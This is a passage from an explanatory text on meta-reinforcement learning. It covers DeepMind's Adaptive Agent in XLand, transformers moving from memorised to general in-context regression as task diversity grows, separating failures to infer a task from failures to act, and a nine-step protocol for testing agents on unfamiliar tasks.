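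Stored data also omit many actions, and a critic can overestimate their value. MetaSTAR generates imagined experience with its predictive model and penalises the values of actions that the data don't support. Qian and colleagues report better and more stable results than earlier offline methods on out-of-distribution tasks and with sparse rewards. Because the method changes both how the agent infers the task and how it learns to act, a higher return alone doesn't show which change helped.

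### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

All these experiments vary one or two features of a small problem. DeepMind instead made the training tasks so varied that almost any test task would resemble some of them.

DeepMind built XLand, a three-dimensional simulated world, for *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). An XLand task combines a game, a world and other players. The games range from fully competitive to fully cooperative, and a program can alter the worlds gradually to produce new physical challenges. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) added *production rules*, which specify what happens when certain objects meet. A rule might turn a black pyramid and a yellow sphere into a purple cube when they touch. The agent gets a reward only while the game's goal is satisfied. If the goal needs a purple cube and the agent hasn't been told the rule,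 it has to find the rule by experiment.

The Adaptive Agent (AdA) is a memory-based agent like *RL²*, but it uses a large transformer instead of a small recurrent network. It keeps its memory across repeated attempts at a task, so it can use a rule it discovered in an earlier attempt.

Combining a modest number of rules can produce a very large number of tasks. With ten kinds of object, and rules that turn any two objects into one, there are 55 possible pairs and ten possible products, so there are 550 possible rules. Choosing three of them gives about 27.6 million sets of rules. An agent could encounter every rule thousands of times in training and still see only a small fraction of the sets.

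AdA's test tasks were held out from training, and some were designed by hand. It adapted to new rules about as quickly as human players, trying out combinations and then repeating what worked. Adaptation improved with larger networks, longer memories, and more numerous and varied training tasks. An automatic curriculum that kept choosing tasks at the edge of the agent's current ability also helped.

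AdA's results are strong evidence that the inner learner can handle new combinations of known parts. The agent improved over repeated attempts, whereas one that had only learned good habits for all XLand tasks would do about as well on its first attempt as on its last. The results don't show that it can handle new kinds of reward, because the held-out tasks used the same kinds of objects, rules and goals as the training tasks. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* also describes the task space as smooth, so most test tasks closely resembled tasks seen in training. A harder test would remove a whole type of rule from training and introduce it only at test time.

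The curriculum makes it harder to say which tasks are familiar to the agent, because it samples some tasks more often than others and so changes the training distribution. The agent's implicit prior reflects how often the curriculum selected each task rather than how often the generator would have produced it.

### When variety replaces memorising

Training on more tasks can help by filling in the gaps between known tasks or by causing the network to learn a different method. The clearest evidence for a change of method comes from work on prediction. In *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression. Each task has a hidden list of weights w. The network sees examples of inputs x with noisy outputs y = w · x + noise and has to predict the next output.

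Training used a fixed collection of M weight lists, w₁ to w_M. The Bayes-optimal method for that collection averages the lists, giving more weight to those that fit the examples:

ŵ = Σᵢ cᵢ wᵢ, with cᵢ proportional to exp( −Σₜ (yₜ − wᵢ · xₜ)² / 2σ² )

where σ² is the variance of the noise. A more general method is ridge regression, which is Bayes-optimal if any weights are possible and follow a standard bell curve:

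ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where X holds the inputs seen so far and I is the identity matrix. If each task has a single weight, the only training weights were −1 and 1, and the true weight is 0.4, the memorising method moves towards 1 as examples accumulate. Further evidence makes it more confident in a wrong answer. Ridge regression moves towards 0.4.

With few training tasks, the transformers behaved like the memorising method and failed on new weights. Once the number of training tasks passed a threshold, they behaved like ridge regression and solved tasks not in the training set. A perfectly trained network would always have memorised, because memorising is optimal for the training tasks. The transformers generalised because their training fell short of that optimum in a way that helped on new tasks.

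The circle suggests why this could also happen in reinforcement learning. If the training goals are at four evenly spaced points on the rim, the Bayes-optimal agent walks in straight lines between them. This route is 10% shorter than following the rim, but it misses every goal on the rim between those points. With 100 training goals, the straight lines are shorter by less than 0.02%. The outer loop then selects for them only very weakly, and an agent that follows the rim finds new goals as easily as training goals.

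The evidence from agents that act is less direct. AdA's improvement with more tasks could reflect a shift from memorising tasks to a general learning method, but it could also reflect better coverage of a smooth task space. Humplik and colleagues' results on Numpad suggest that several hundred training tasks can be too few. One network may also keep both methods, as the transformers that Yan, Yang and Zhong trained on dice seemed to do, and could then look like a memoriser or a general learner depending on the test.

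A controlled test would train copies of one agent on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 goals, with the same total experience for each copy. It would then compare each copy's search with the best search for its own training goals and the best search for the whole range of goals. The threshold would be the number of training goals at which agents stop resembling the best search for their own training goals. It would probably differ between environments, because it depends on how much memorising the goals increases return.

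### Failing to infer and failing to act

A low return on an unfamiliar task can have several causes. The four-legged robot may never search beyond 0.5 units. It may find a goal at 0.7 and then return to 0.5, because its memory can't represent a goal further out. Or it may remember the goal's location correctly but fall over on the way. Better exploration would fix only the first of these problems.

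To separate these causes, the evaluator can give the agent conclusive evidence about the task and measure its return again:

best return − agent's return = (best return − return when told) + (return when told − agent's return)

The first bracket after the equals sign is the loss from acting badly, and the second is the loss from having to find out the task. For the agent trained with 99.9% task A and tested on task B, the best return over ten pulls is 8. The agent earns 8 if the evaluator sets its belief to task B, so it loses nothing from acting badly. It loses 4.56 from having to find out the task. Even an agent with an equal prior would lose 0.79 of this, and the remaining 3.77 comes from the wrong prior.

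How an evaluator can tell the agent what the task is depends on the agent's design. An evaluator can give a belief-network agent the correct belief directly if its labels can describe the new task. With VariBAD, the evaluator can try many values of the embedding z and keep the one with the highest return. If no value works, the policy probably can't perform the task. With RL², the evaluator can feed in a record of an episode that found the goal. The movements in the record should resemble the agent's own, because otherwise the record will also be unfamiliar to the agent.

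If an agent that is told the task acts skilfully but pursues the wrong goal, the problem may be goal misgeneralisation rather than a failure to adapt. If the agent does well at first and then fails when the task switches, it may have handled the unfamiliar task correctly but acted as if the task would not change.

### A test protocol

1. Record the tasks that the agent actually trained on, including the effect of any curriculum. Without this record, nobody can say which test tasks are unfamiliar.
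2. Measure performance on new tasks from the training distribution. A drop on shifted tasks means little unless the agent does well here.
3. Test changed proportions, values between those in training, values beyond them, new combinations and new kinds of reward separately. Use several sizes of shift for each, as a single average hides the point at which the agent breaks down.
4. For every test distribution, train a separate agent directly on it and report its return. Otherwise a task that is simply easier will look like successful adaptation.
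5. Plot return for each episode of the lifetime. A high but flat curve suggests good general habits, and a rising one suggests that the agent is learning about the task.
6. Check where the agent searches. If it never visits the places where the new rewards are, the test has not measured its inference.
7. Give the agent conclusive evidence about the task, and divide the shortfall into what it loses by acting badly and what it loses by having to find out.
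8. State how much experience of the test distribution each method used, including any for choosing between agents or updating weights, and give every method the same amount.
9. Repeat the training several times and report every run. Agents that are equally good on the training tasks can still differ on unfamiliar ones, because training never selected between them there.
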